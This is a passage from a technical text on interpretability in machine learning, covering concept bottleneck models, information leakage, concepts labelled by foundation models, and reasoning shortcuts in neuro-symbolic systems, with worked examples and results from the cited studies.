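In the last row, the uncorrected network performed at about chance level. The corrected network did much better but still lost 8 to 13 points when only the background changed. Part of that loss may come from the unnatural look of the edited images. If not, the network still depended on the agar to some extent, although the heatmaps suggested otherwise.

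The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. The network never fully ignored the background under any settings the team tried. They suggest that the leaf's most useful signals lie outside the visible range, so although the penalty discouraged the network from using the agar, a colour photograph gave it little to use instead.

Schramowski and colleagues state that the method assumes the explanations are faithful and the person's feedback is right. Marking also works only if a person can point to the shortcut. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions of the film were each enough to identify the hospital, so marking the metal token would have left the shortcut almost intact.

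### Concept bottlenecks

A developer can instead specify the grounds a predictor should use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied two-stage predictors. The first function, g, takes the input x and predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur". The second, f, computes the answer from those predictions alone, so the output is f(g(x)).

There are three ways to train such a predictor. Independent training fits g to people's concept labels and fits f to compute answers from the same labels. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to compute answers from g's predictions, including the mistaken ones. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss, so a small λ lets g's predictions depart from people's labels when that improves the answers.

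Koh and colleagues graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten signs that radiologists assess. The typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all three kinds of bottleneck, and 0.44 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not increase the error. It did when the task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes. The standard network was wrong on 17.5 per cent of photographs, the joint bottleneck on 19.9 per cent and the other two on about 24 per cent.

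A user can correct such a predictor's concept values by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she changes that one value and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with recorded labels, and correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The correction changes a value in the model, not in the patient. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting "swelling" could therefore make a grade more accurate even though swelling does not cause arthritis. This is useful in diagnosis, where the effects of a disease are often the best evidence for it.

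Unlike the penalty, the bottleneck guarantees that the image can affect the answer only through the concept values, whatever happens in training. But nothing guarantees that those values mean what their names suggest, or that g predicts them on good grounds. In the bird data, individual labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the attributes that most of them had. Every crow might then be labelled black-winged, even if its wings were hidden. A network can predict "black wings" well on such data by first recognising the crow, although it was meant to recognise the crow from attributes such as black wings.

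Another experiment tested whether g learns shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes so that each species had its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network was wrong on 62.7 per cent of the test images and the bottlenecks on 48 to 50 per cent. The bottlenecks did better because many species share an attribute such as a wing colour, so each attribute appeared on many backgrounds. But their error rate was still about twice their rate on ordinary photographs, and their errors on the concepts had also roughly doubled. The pasting may explain some of the increase, but the backgrounds probably affected the concept predictions too.

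### Leakage

A concept value is usually a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, and the score can carry information unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes leakage as the most fundamental drawback of learning from labelled concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested whether a predictor could tell if a handwritten digit was odd or even from scores for only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help. The predictor was still right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores varied with how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5, which revealed something about which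 other digit it was. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concepts before the odd-or-even task, so the scores leaked this information without being trained to improve the predictor's answers.

Joint training makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the numbers. When those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. When their signs differ, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third number. The two concepts fail to distinguish a random positive case from a random negative case only when the signs differ in both cases, and guessing is then right half the time. The best possible AUC from the two concepts is therefore 1 − ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.875. The jointly trained predictor reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third number in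 the scores for the other two.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* why this matters in medicine. Suppose a predictor recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the predictor's score for grade also encodes clues about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will erase those clues, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

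They measure the leak for concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the concept's true value, ĉᵢ is the network's score for it, and y is the answer. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The measure is above zero when the score carries more information about the answer than the concept's true value does.

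Accuracy doesn't reveal the leak. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks, differing only in λ, on pictures of simple shapes. Both had perfect accuracy on concepts and answers, to three decimal places. The team then replaced all the concept scores with the concepts' true values. One predictor was as accurate as an answer function trained on true values, but the other was 67 points less accurate. Its scores had all been on the correct side of one half, but its answers depended on their exact values, which the replacement removed.

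Rounding each concept to yes or no and training the answer function only on true concept values rules out leakage by construction. But g can still have bad grounds for its concept predictions. It could, for example, output "yes" for a bone spur because of the hospital's marker. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about an image, so accurate answers are weak evidence that the listed concepts are the relevant ones.

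Low leakage scores can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of about 0.05 for a standard bottleneck, 0.10 and 0.11 for two more elaborate designs, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scored lowest because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so putting extra information in the concepts would not have helped its predictions.

### Incomplete lists of concepts

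Leakage often occurs because the list of concepts is incomplete. A predictor that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will either make mistakes or get the information elsewhere. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete and that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

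He kept only 22 concepts for the bird task and compared two predictors. The first, an independently trained strict bottleneck, identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. The second had 500 unlabelled values alongside the 22 concepts, and its training included an extra loss for wrong answers when the concepts were set to their true values. It identified 73.3 per cent, predicted the concepts almost as well, and responded better to corrections. On average, the two predictors shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted values for each species. When the second was trained without the extra loss, they shared only 2.0.

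This is good evidence that a leaky predictor can use its named concepts sensibly and accept corrections. We learn less from it about what else the predictor relies on. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two predictors comes from information that nobody has named, and some of that information could come from the background. Such shortcuts are the main worry for anyone asking whether the predictor is right for good reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that they are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a problem for all neural networks.

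In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) want a predictor to learn unknown concepts but not shortcuts. One reason is that experts' lists of concepts omit useful signs. For example, an earlier network learned that a narrowed windpipe of a certain shape helps to identify a flare-up of chronic lung disease, a sign that most doctors would probably have left off their list.

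Suppose the correct answer is Y = C + U, where C is a known concept and U is an unknown one, and a shortcut S happens to equal C throughout the training data. A predictor that sees all three can fit the data perfectly with (1 − t)C + U + tS, for any t. The solution with the smallest weights has t = 0.5, so it relies on S as much as on C. A bottleneck that passes only C keeps the predictor from using S, but also from using U.

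Their simpler method fits a predictor to C, then trains a second one on the remaining error. If U is unrelated to the shortcut S, that error depends only on U, and S doesn't help predict it. The method fails when U and S are related. For example, if U tends to rise by half a unit when C rises by one, the first predictor learns 1.5C, leaving an error of U − 0.5C. Because S equals C in the training data, U − 0.5S fits that error equally well, so the second predictor can use the shortcut with a negative weight.

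Their other method trains everything together, with a larger penalty on weights for learned features than on weights for known concepts. In the example, C can replace S with a smaller penalty, but nothing with a smaller penalty can replace U. They tested both methods on bird photographs in which the amount of visual noise was linked to the species during training.

| Predictor | Noise linked to species | No link |
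|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Known concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Known concepts, then remaining error | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Known and learned together, with penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Both methods matched the standard network's accuracy without its dependence on noise. Wang and colleagues prove that the penalty method recovers the correct weights in linear cases like the example above, and that the simpler method does so if U is also unrelated to S. Both methods also assume that the shortcut does not affect the known concepts and adds no information about the answer once those concepts are known. Someone who does not know what the shortcut is cannot test either assumption.

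An experiment with chest X-rays violated the second assumption. The task was to detect fluid in the lungs, and the team selected training images so that men had the condition more often. When they reversed this link in the test images, every method did considerably worse, although the penalty method still did better than the alternatives tested. The "known concepts" were 2,048 internal values from a network trained to detect enlarged hearts, rather than concepts a doctor could list. The human contribution was the judgement that the two conditions are related, and nobody had checked what each value represented.

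### Judgements of similarity

People know more about how things are related than they can list as attributes. For example, they can tell that a lizard is more like a dog than a leaf before naming what the two animals share. Researchers collect this knowledge by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out.

A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, and comparing two lists gives a similarity s. Given three pictures i, j and k, the probability that the network treats i and j as the matching pair is exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]. If a network gives a green lizard and a leaf a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the leaf 0, it picks the dog as the odd one out with a probability of about 67 per cent. If people usually pick the leaf, training on their choices raises the similarity between the lizard and the dog.

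Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used this kind of training on large vision models. There are too few human judgements to retrain such models directly, so the researchers first adapted one model to imitate people's choices. They used this teacher to generate human-like similarity judgements for a much larger set of images, then trained other models to match those judgements. These models agreed better with people, both on fine distinctions and on broad ones such as animal versus object. They also did better on various other tasks, including classification under distribution shift.

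The improvement under shift suggests that human similarity judgements contain information that ordinary labels lack. It doesn't show which features produced the improvement, because the training constrains only how close together the network places pictures. If every cow in the judged pictures stood on grass, the network could group the cows by the grass and still match the human judgements. So this method discourages groupings that people would find absurd, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the grounds for a particular answer.

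Fitting a network's representations to human similarity judgements can also damage what the network has already learned. In 2023, Muttenthaler and other colleagues reported that doing this alone disturbed the finer relations between similar images and made the network worse at later tasks, so they had to add a constraint that preserved those relations. Similarity also depends on the purpose. A whale resembles a shark to someone steering a boat and a cow to someone studying lungs, and an odd-one-out question does not specify which comparison to make.

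### Concepts supplied by language models

Paying radiologists or birdwatchers to label concepts is expensive, so developers now often use other models to supply the concepts. A language model lists phrases that might help to identify each category, such as "long curved beak". A vision-language model, trained on pictures paired with text, then scores how well each training image fits each phrase. The bottleneck learns from these scores instead of human concept labels.

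Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested what is lost when foundation models supply the concept labels. They took three collections of images that already had reliable concept labels and gave every predictor the same list of concepts. The predictors also differed in how their final layer was trained and, for two of the collections, in the network that processed the images, so the source of the labels may not fully explain the results. The table compares a bottleneck trained on the reference labels with a "label-free" one trained on scores from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. It gives an F1 score for the answers, where 1 is perfect, and a leakage score between 0 and 1, which is above zero when the predicted concepts reveal more about the answer than the true ones do.

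| Images | Source of concepts | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | Reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Computer-drawn shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Faces | Reference labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Birds | Reference labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The label-free predictor gave about equally good answers using much worse concepts. An ordinary AUC below 0.5 would be worse than guessing, so it is safer to use these AUCs to compare predictors than to treat them as absolute measures. The task for the faces was to tell men from women. Debole and colleagues illustrate the danger with a predictor that wrongly detects a necktie and therefore classifies the face as male, an answer that may be right even though the stated reason is false.

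The bird results again show that low leakage does not guarantee accurate concepts. The label-free predictor scored only 0.01 for leakage on birds, although its concepts matched the reference labels worst of all. Leakage in this sense requires the predicted concepts to be better clues than the true ones, and concepts can be wrong without being better clues.

The quality of the labels depended heavily on the model and the images. Another vision-language model, Grounding DINO, labelled the birds almost as the reference did. Of the attributes it reported, 97 per cent were correct, and it found 90 per cent of those present. A bottleneck trained on its labels had a concept AUC of 0.79. On the computer-drawn shapes, only 18 per cent of the concepts it reported were correct, although the concepts were simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings were too unlike its training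 images.

They tested fairly small models because larger ones cost more to run, and current models would probably label images better. Better labels would not necessarily stop leakage, though. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still found strong leakage in the label-free design, because its answer function reads information about the category from the continuous concept scores. One test in the paper retrains each predictor with concept labels taken from other images. These labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a predictor that remains accurate must get its information another way. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

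Long lists are another concern, and published label-free predictors have used up to ten thousand phrases. Three of these predictors were less accurate on birds when Debole and colleagues restricted them to the 112 reference attributes, even though those attributes are enough to identify the species well. The longer lists may therefore help mainly by giving the network more places to store information, whether or not the phrases describe anything in the picture. This would fit Mahinpei and colleagues' result with random concepts.

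It is therefore unclear whose knowledge these predictors receive. The phrases come from what people have written about birds or diseases, and the scores from how people have captioned pictures, but nobody with the relevant expertise has looked at the image and judged that the concept applies. When a radiologist labels a bone spur, training pushes the network's concept towards hers, whereas a label from a vision-language model pushes it towards that model's version of the concept, including any shortcut behind it. If the model has learned to give "necktie" a high score for any image of a man, the bottleneck will learn to do the same, and "necktie" will appear as a reason for its predictions.

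Espinosa Zarlenga adds that this approach needs concepts people can put into words and models that can recognise them in specialised images, which rules out some of the tasks where help is most needed. A language model's list is still a useful draft, because experts can strike out irrelevant phrases and check a sample of the labels much faster than they can label every image. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label only the concepts that the models handle badly.

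## Supplying rules, and how a predictor can obey them with the wrong concepts

A concept bottleneck learns from examples how to turn its concepts into an answer, but sometimes people already know that step. For example, traffic law determines whether a driver must stop, given what is on the road. Developers can then write the rule themselves and train a network only to supply the concepts the rule needs. These systems, called neuro-symbolic, are appealing because their answers follow a known rule and people can read the reasons for them. But the rule operates on whatever the network outputs, so the system may obey the rule even if the network uses "pedestrian" for something other than pedestrians.

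### How the rule trains the network

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain these systems with a simplified driving task. A network looks at a picture from a dashboard camera and estimates the probability that it shows a red light and the probability that it shows a pedestrian. Under the rule, the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise it may go. If the network gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent, the probability that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The system therefore outputs "stop" with a probability of 0.92. In general,

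p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x)

where x is the input, y is an answer, and the sum runs over every combination of concepts c from which the rule gives y.

The training examples usually contain pictures and correct answers but no concept labels. Training makes the correct answer more probable, and if that answer is "stop", raising the probability of either a red light or a pedestrian will help. In this example, a small increase in the red-light probability helps eight times as much as the same increase in the pedestrian probability, whichever of the two is in the picture. Training can therefore make a network that initially mistakes a pedestrian for a red light more confident in its mistake.

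### Two images and two rules

A smaller case shows exactly when this can happen. Each input is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the rule outputs whether the two symbols differ. A single network assigns a symbol to each image separately. If it assigns the same symbol to every image of a 0, and the same symbol to every image of a 1, four mappings are possible. The table also shows the results for a rule that outputs the sum instead.

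| A 0 is read as | A 1 is read as | "Do they differ?" | "What is the sum?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always right | Always right |
| 1 | 0 | Always right | Wrong when the images match |
| 0 | 0 | Wrong when the images differ | Wrong unless both are 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Wrong when the images differ | Wrong unless both are 1 |

With the first rule, two of the four maps give perfect answers. One is the intended map, and the other swaps 0 and 1, so it gets every concept wrong. Training does not favor the intended map over the swapped one, and more examples would not change that. With the sum, only the intended map gives perfect answers.

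The question "do they differ?" has the same answer after we swap the names 0 and 1 throughout, just as the rules in a graph of directions still held after we swapped "west" and "east". Addition treats 0 and 1 differently, so the correct sums show which is which. So only some rules fix the meaning of their concepts. An inferentialist could welcome the addition rule, because the role of "0" in it settles what "0" stands for, although only with the help of images and correct answers.

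In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) defined a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule. The training answers are all correct if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

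for every combination g that occurs in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of maps α that meet this condition, minus one for the intended map. This counts only networks that always report the same concepts for the same true ones. A network can also hedge between several such maps, but for systems that use probabilities as above, Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that if there are no shortcuts of the first kind, there are no hedged ones either.

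### Pedestrians and red lights

The driving rule requires the car to stop for either a pedestrian or a red light, so a network can label every pedestrian as a red light and the car will still stop. Marconato and colleagues imagine that developers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule allowing the ambulance to ignore red lights in an emergency. If someone steps into the road during an emergency, the network labels the person as a red light and the ambulance drives on. Testing the original car's decisions could not have revealed this fault, even with every combination of lights and pedestrians, because those decisions were all correct.

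Using the wrong concept causes problems even if the rule stays the same. If a passenger asks why the car stopped, the explanation given will be a red light on a road that has none. A proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active doesn't show that it stops for pedestrians, just as a formal proof of a misstated theorem doesn't prove the intended one.

The car's argument is formally valid: if there is a red light, the car must stop; there is a red light; so it must stop. The second premise is false and the conclusion is true, as in Gettier's story of Smith and the ten coins. Unlike Smith, the car isn't right by luck, because it stops for a pedestrian, which is a good reason to stop. If we renamed the concept "red light or pedestrian", every step would be sound. Renaming a concept could not fix the Covid detector's reasoning, because the style of a letter is irrelevant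 to the lungs.

So this fault causes trouble when people believe the name and act on it, for example by writing a new rule or correcting a concept by hand. Marconato and colleagues accept in their overview that reasoning shortcuts don't matter to someone who wants only correct answers that comply with the original rule. A network can have both faults, for example if it detects pedestrians by the stripes of a crossing and then reports them as red lights.

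### When shortcuts exist

A shortcut needs a rule that gives the correct answer from the wrong concepts, and a network flexible enough to learn those concepts. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the design of the network, and what training rewards.

A rule that gives a different answer for every combination of concepts allows no shortcuts. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 2a + b is such a rule, because it gives each of the four combinations its own value. The rule "a or b" gives the same answer for three of them. If the network reads the whole input at once and training includes every combination, it can map M combinations that share an answer among themselves in Mᴹ ways. For "a or b", that makes 3³ = 27 maps with perfect answers, 26 of them shortcuts. The driving rule has this form. Most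 useful rules allow some shortcuts, since there are usually far more combinations of concepts than answers.

Gaps in the training data create further shortcuts. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. If we add the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, only the intended reading fits. In the two-image case, even the sum doesn't determine which symbol each image stands for if the two images in every training pair differ, because the sum is then always 1.

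The network's design determines how many maps are available. If a network reads two binary images together instead of separately, it has 256 possible maps. Of these, 16 always answer "do they differ?" correctly, and four always give the correct sum, because the network can confuse "0 then 1" with "1 then 0". Marconato and colleagues tested the effect of design by training systems to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair. When the network read both digits together, between 83 and 100 per cent of the systems with nearly perfect answers had learned a shortcut, depending on the type of system. None had when the network had to read each digit separately. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, likewise conclude that much depends on how designers connect the rules to the network.

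Developers can look for shortcuts before they train anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the rules as a puzzle and search for every solution. In one example, a system has to match four kinds of image with the symbols 0 to 3, using each symbol once. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3. Eight assignments satisfy them, and only one is intended. Telling the system that the second kind of image is a 1 leaves two. (The paper says four, which is correct only if two kinds of image may share a symbol.)

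If two symbols in a solution can be swapped without breaking the rules, the rules allow a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that rules can also allow shortcuts when every such swap breaks them. For example, the symbols 0, 1 and 2 might be arranged in a circle, with rules requiring only that the second image be one step after the first and the third one step after the second. Swapping any two symbols breaks these rules, but moving all three one step round the circle does not. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) explains that when such a relabelling turns one shortcut into another, testers can treat the two as the same failure with different labels.

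A full search for shortcuts can be slow. Checking a proposed shortcut is quick, but Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for all sets of rules.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. In the two-image case, labelling one 0 is enough if the network classifies other 0s the same way, because the label excludes the swap and the rule excludes the two remaining alternatives. But a sufficiently flexible network could memorise the labelled image and still classify all the other 0s as 1s.

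Another remedy is to train the same concepts on several tasks, so that they have to satisfy several rules. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of system on a few pairs of digits to predict the sum, the product or both. With the sum alone, all three types had concept F1 scores of about 0 out of 100. With the product alone they scored between 38 and 78, and with both they scored at least 98.

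The extra task has to be well chosen. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state that for the example pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, only the intended reading gives both the correct sums and the correct products. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 also gets both right. Asking whether the first digit is larger would exclude that swap, but adding only this question to the sum is not enough, because reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 satisfies both. Only the intended reading satisfies all three tasks.

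Developers can also train the system to reconstruct the input from its concepts. This discourages merging concepts, because a network that labels both 2 and 5 as "4" loses the information needed to redraw them. It doesn't prevent swaps, which keep all the information under the wrong names.

*Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a newer remedy that gives each concept a prototype. The network places each image at a point in a space, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its few labelled examples. If d(c) is an image's distance from the prototype for concept c, the probability of that concept is exp(−d(c)²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all competing concepts. An image at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 0 and 3 from the prototype for 1 therefore has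 a probability of about 88 per cent of being a 0. Training on the rule moves the image's position, but its distance from the labelled examples always affects the result.

They compared remedies on an addition task that includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can swap even and odd digits here and still get every sum right, since two odd digits can have the same sum as two even ones. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts, this time out of 1. DeepProbLog calculates probabilities as in the driving example, and Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth. Semantic Loss penalises conflicts with the rule during training but does not apply the rule afterwards.

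| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reward for using all concepts evenly | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9, plus that reward | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| One labelled image per digit, used for pretraining | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
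| One labelled image per digit, used as prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

All these networks read each digit separately, but that precaution was not enough once most pairs were missing. The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because both methods started from the same ten labelled images. The prototypes made much better use of those images, even though the pretrained networks also had more than 150 altered copies of them. On a task with coloured shapes, though, pretraining did almost as well as prototypes. Prototypes also need examples of nearly every concept. When one concept in the shapes task had no examples, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and when two had none, it fell to 0.42.

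Real driving pictures are much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 pictures with 21 concepts each, and the concept score rose from 0.08 to only 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With the prototypes, the network did merge fewer concepts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used far more concept labels on the same collection and raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61 out of 100, while its score for the answers fell from 71 to 68. The two papers' scores are not comparable, since their starting points differ so much. Still, neither remedy produced concepts reliable enough to trust in an ambulance.

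The theory behind prototypes suggests why, because its guarantee assumes that images of the same concept gather in one region of the space, so that one label can stand for all of them. Images of handwritten digits gather easily, but images of pedestrians may not, since pedestrians appear at different distances, in different light and partly behind cars. Like training on similarity judgements, the method also doesn't specify which shared feature should group the images, so pedestrian images might be grouped by the presence of a crossing.

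Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. BEARS, a method from Marconato and colleagues, trains several networks and encourages them to interpret the inputs differently while still answering correctly. If one network reads the two images as intended and another swaps 0 and 1, averaging their predictions gives each symbol a probability of one half, though both networks still correctly determine whether the images show different symbols. A person can then label only the doubtful concepts.

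Many single networks cannot do this, because they treat the concepts as independent. Shown a 1 and a 0, such a network could represent its uncertainty only by giving each image a 50% chance of being a 1. It would then give "1 and 1" and "0 and 0" a 25% chance each, so the system would be wrong half the time about whether the images differ.

### When the rule is learned too

All of this assumes that someone knows the rule. If the system has to learn it along with the concepts, even addition no longer determines what the symbols mean. A network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 while the system learns the rule 2 − (a + b), which then gives the correct sum every time. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, regard this as harmless, because a person can compare the concepts with a few labelled images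 and rename them, which turns the rule into ordinary addition. They use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for concepts and a rule that together fit the training answers but that no such renaming can turn into the intended pair.

Their main example asks whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs include every combination of even and odd except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system can map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, then subtract the second number from the first. For 7 and 2 it gets 1, meaning "odd", and for 7 and 3 it gets 0, meaning "even". For 2 and 7 it gets −1, which means neither.

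Of the two departures from the intended solution, only the subtraction is a real error, because it gives wrong answers to the question the system was built for. Reading only whether a digit is odd is a sensible way to answer that question, and a person might do the same, although the concepts would be useless for adding prices. Supplying the rule would have prevented the subtraction but not the coarse reading of the digits. Leaving the rule open also allows far more shortcuts. In a small version of the task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when it is learned.

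Their experiments show the same contrast between the two rules as the worked example. When a concept bottleneck without concept labels was trained on addition with every kind of pair, it scored 0.99 for its concepts and 1.00 for its rule, after the researchers matched its concepts to the true ones. When it was trained to tell whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for its answers but 0.09 for its concepts and 0.54 for its rule.

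They then trained the bottleneck without even–odd pairs, with different kinds of help. "Rule labels" are true digits paired with correct answers, and they train the rule directly. The table shows F1 scores for the answers.

| Help during training | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit, then odd digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule labels | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
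| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without help, the system got nearly all the missing pairs wrong, as the subtraction rule would. Complete concept labels alone were not enough, because a system can read every digit correctly and still learn a rule that works only for the pairs it has seen. Even with both kinds of help, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on average when the researchers gave it the true digits from the missing pairs, and results varied widely between runs.

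In the odd-or-even task, neither reconstruction nor the reward for using all concepts evenly improved the concepts or the rule. Training the network to give the same concepts for slightly altered copies of an image, and different concepts for different images, reduced the merging of digits. But the system can't learn from this training what to do with an even digit followed by an odd one, so someone has to supply examples of such pairs or the rule itself.
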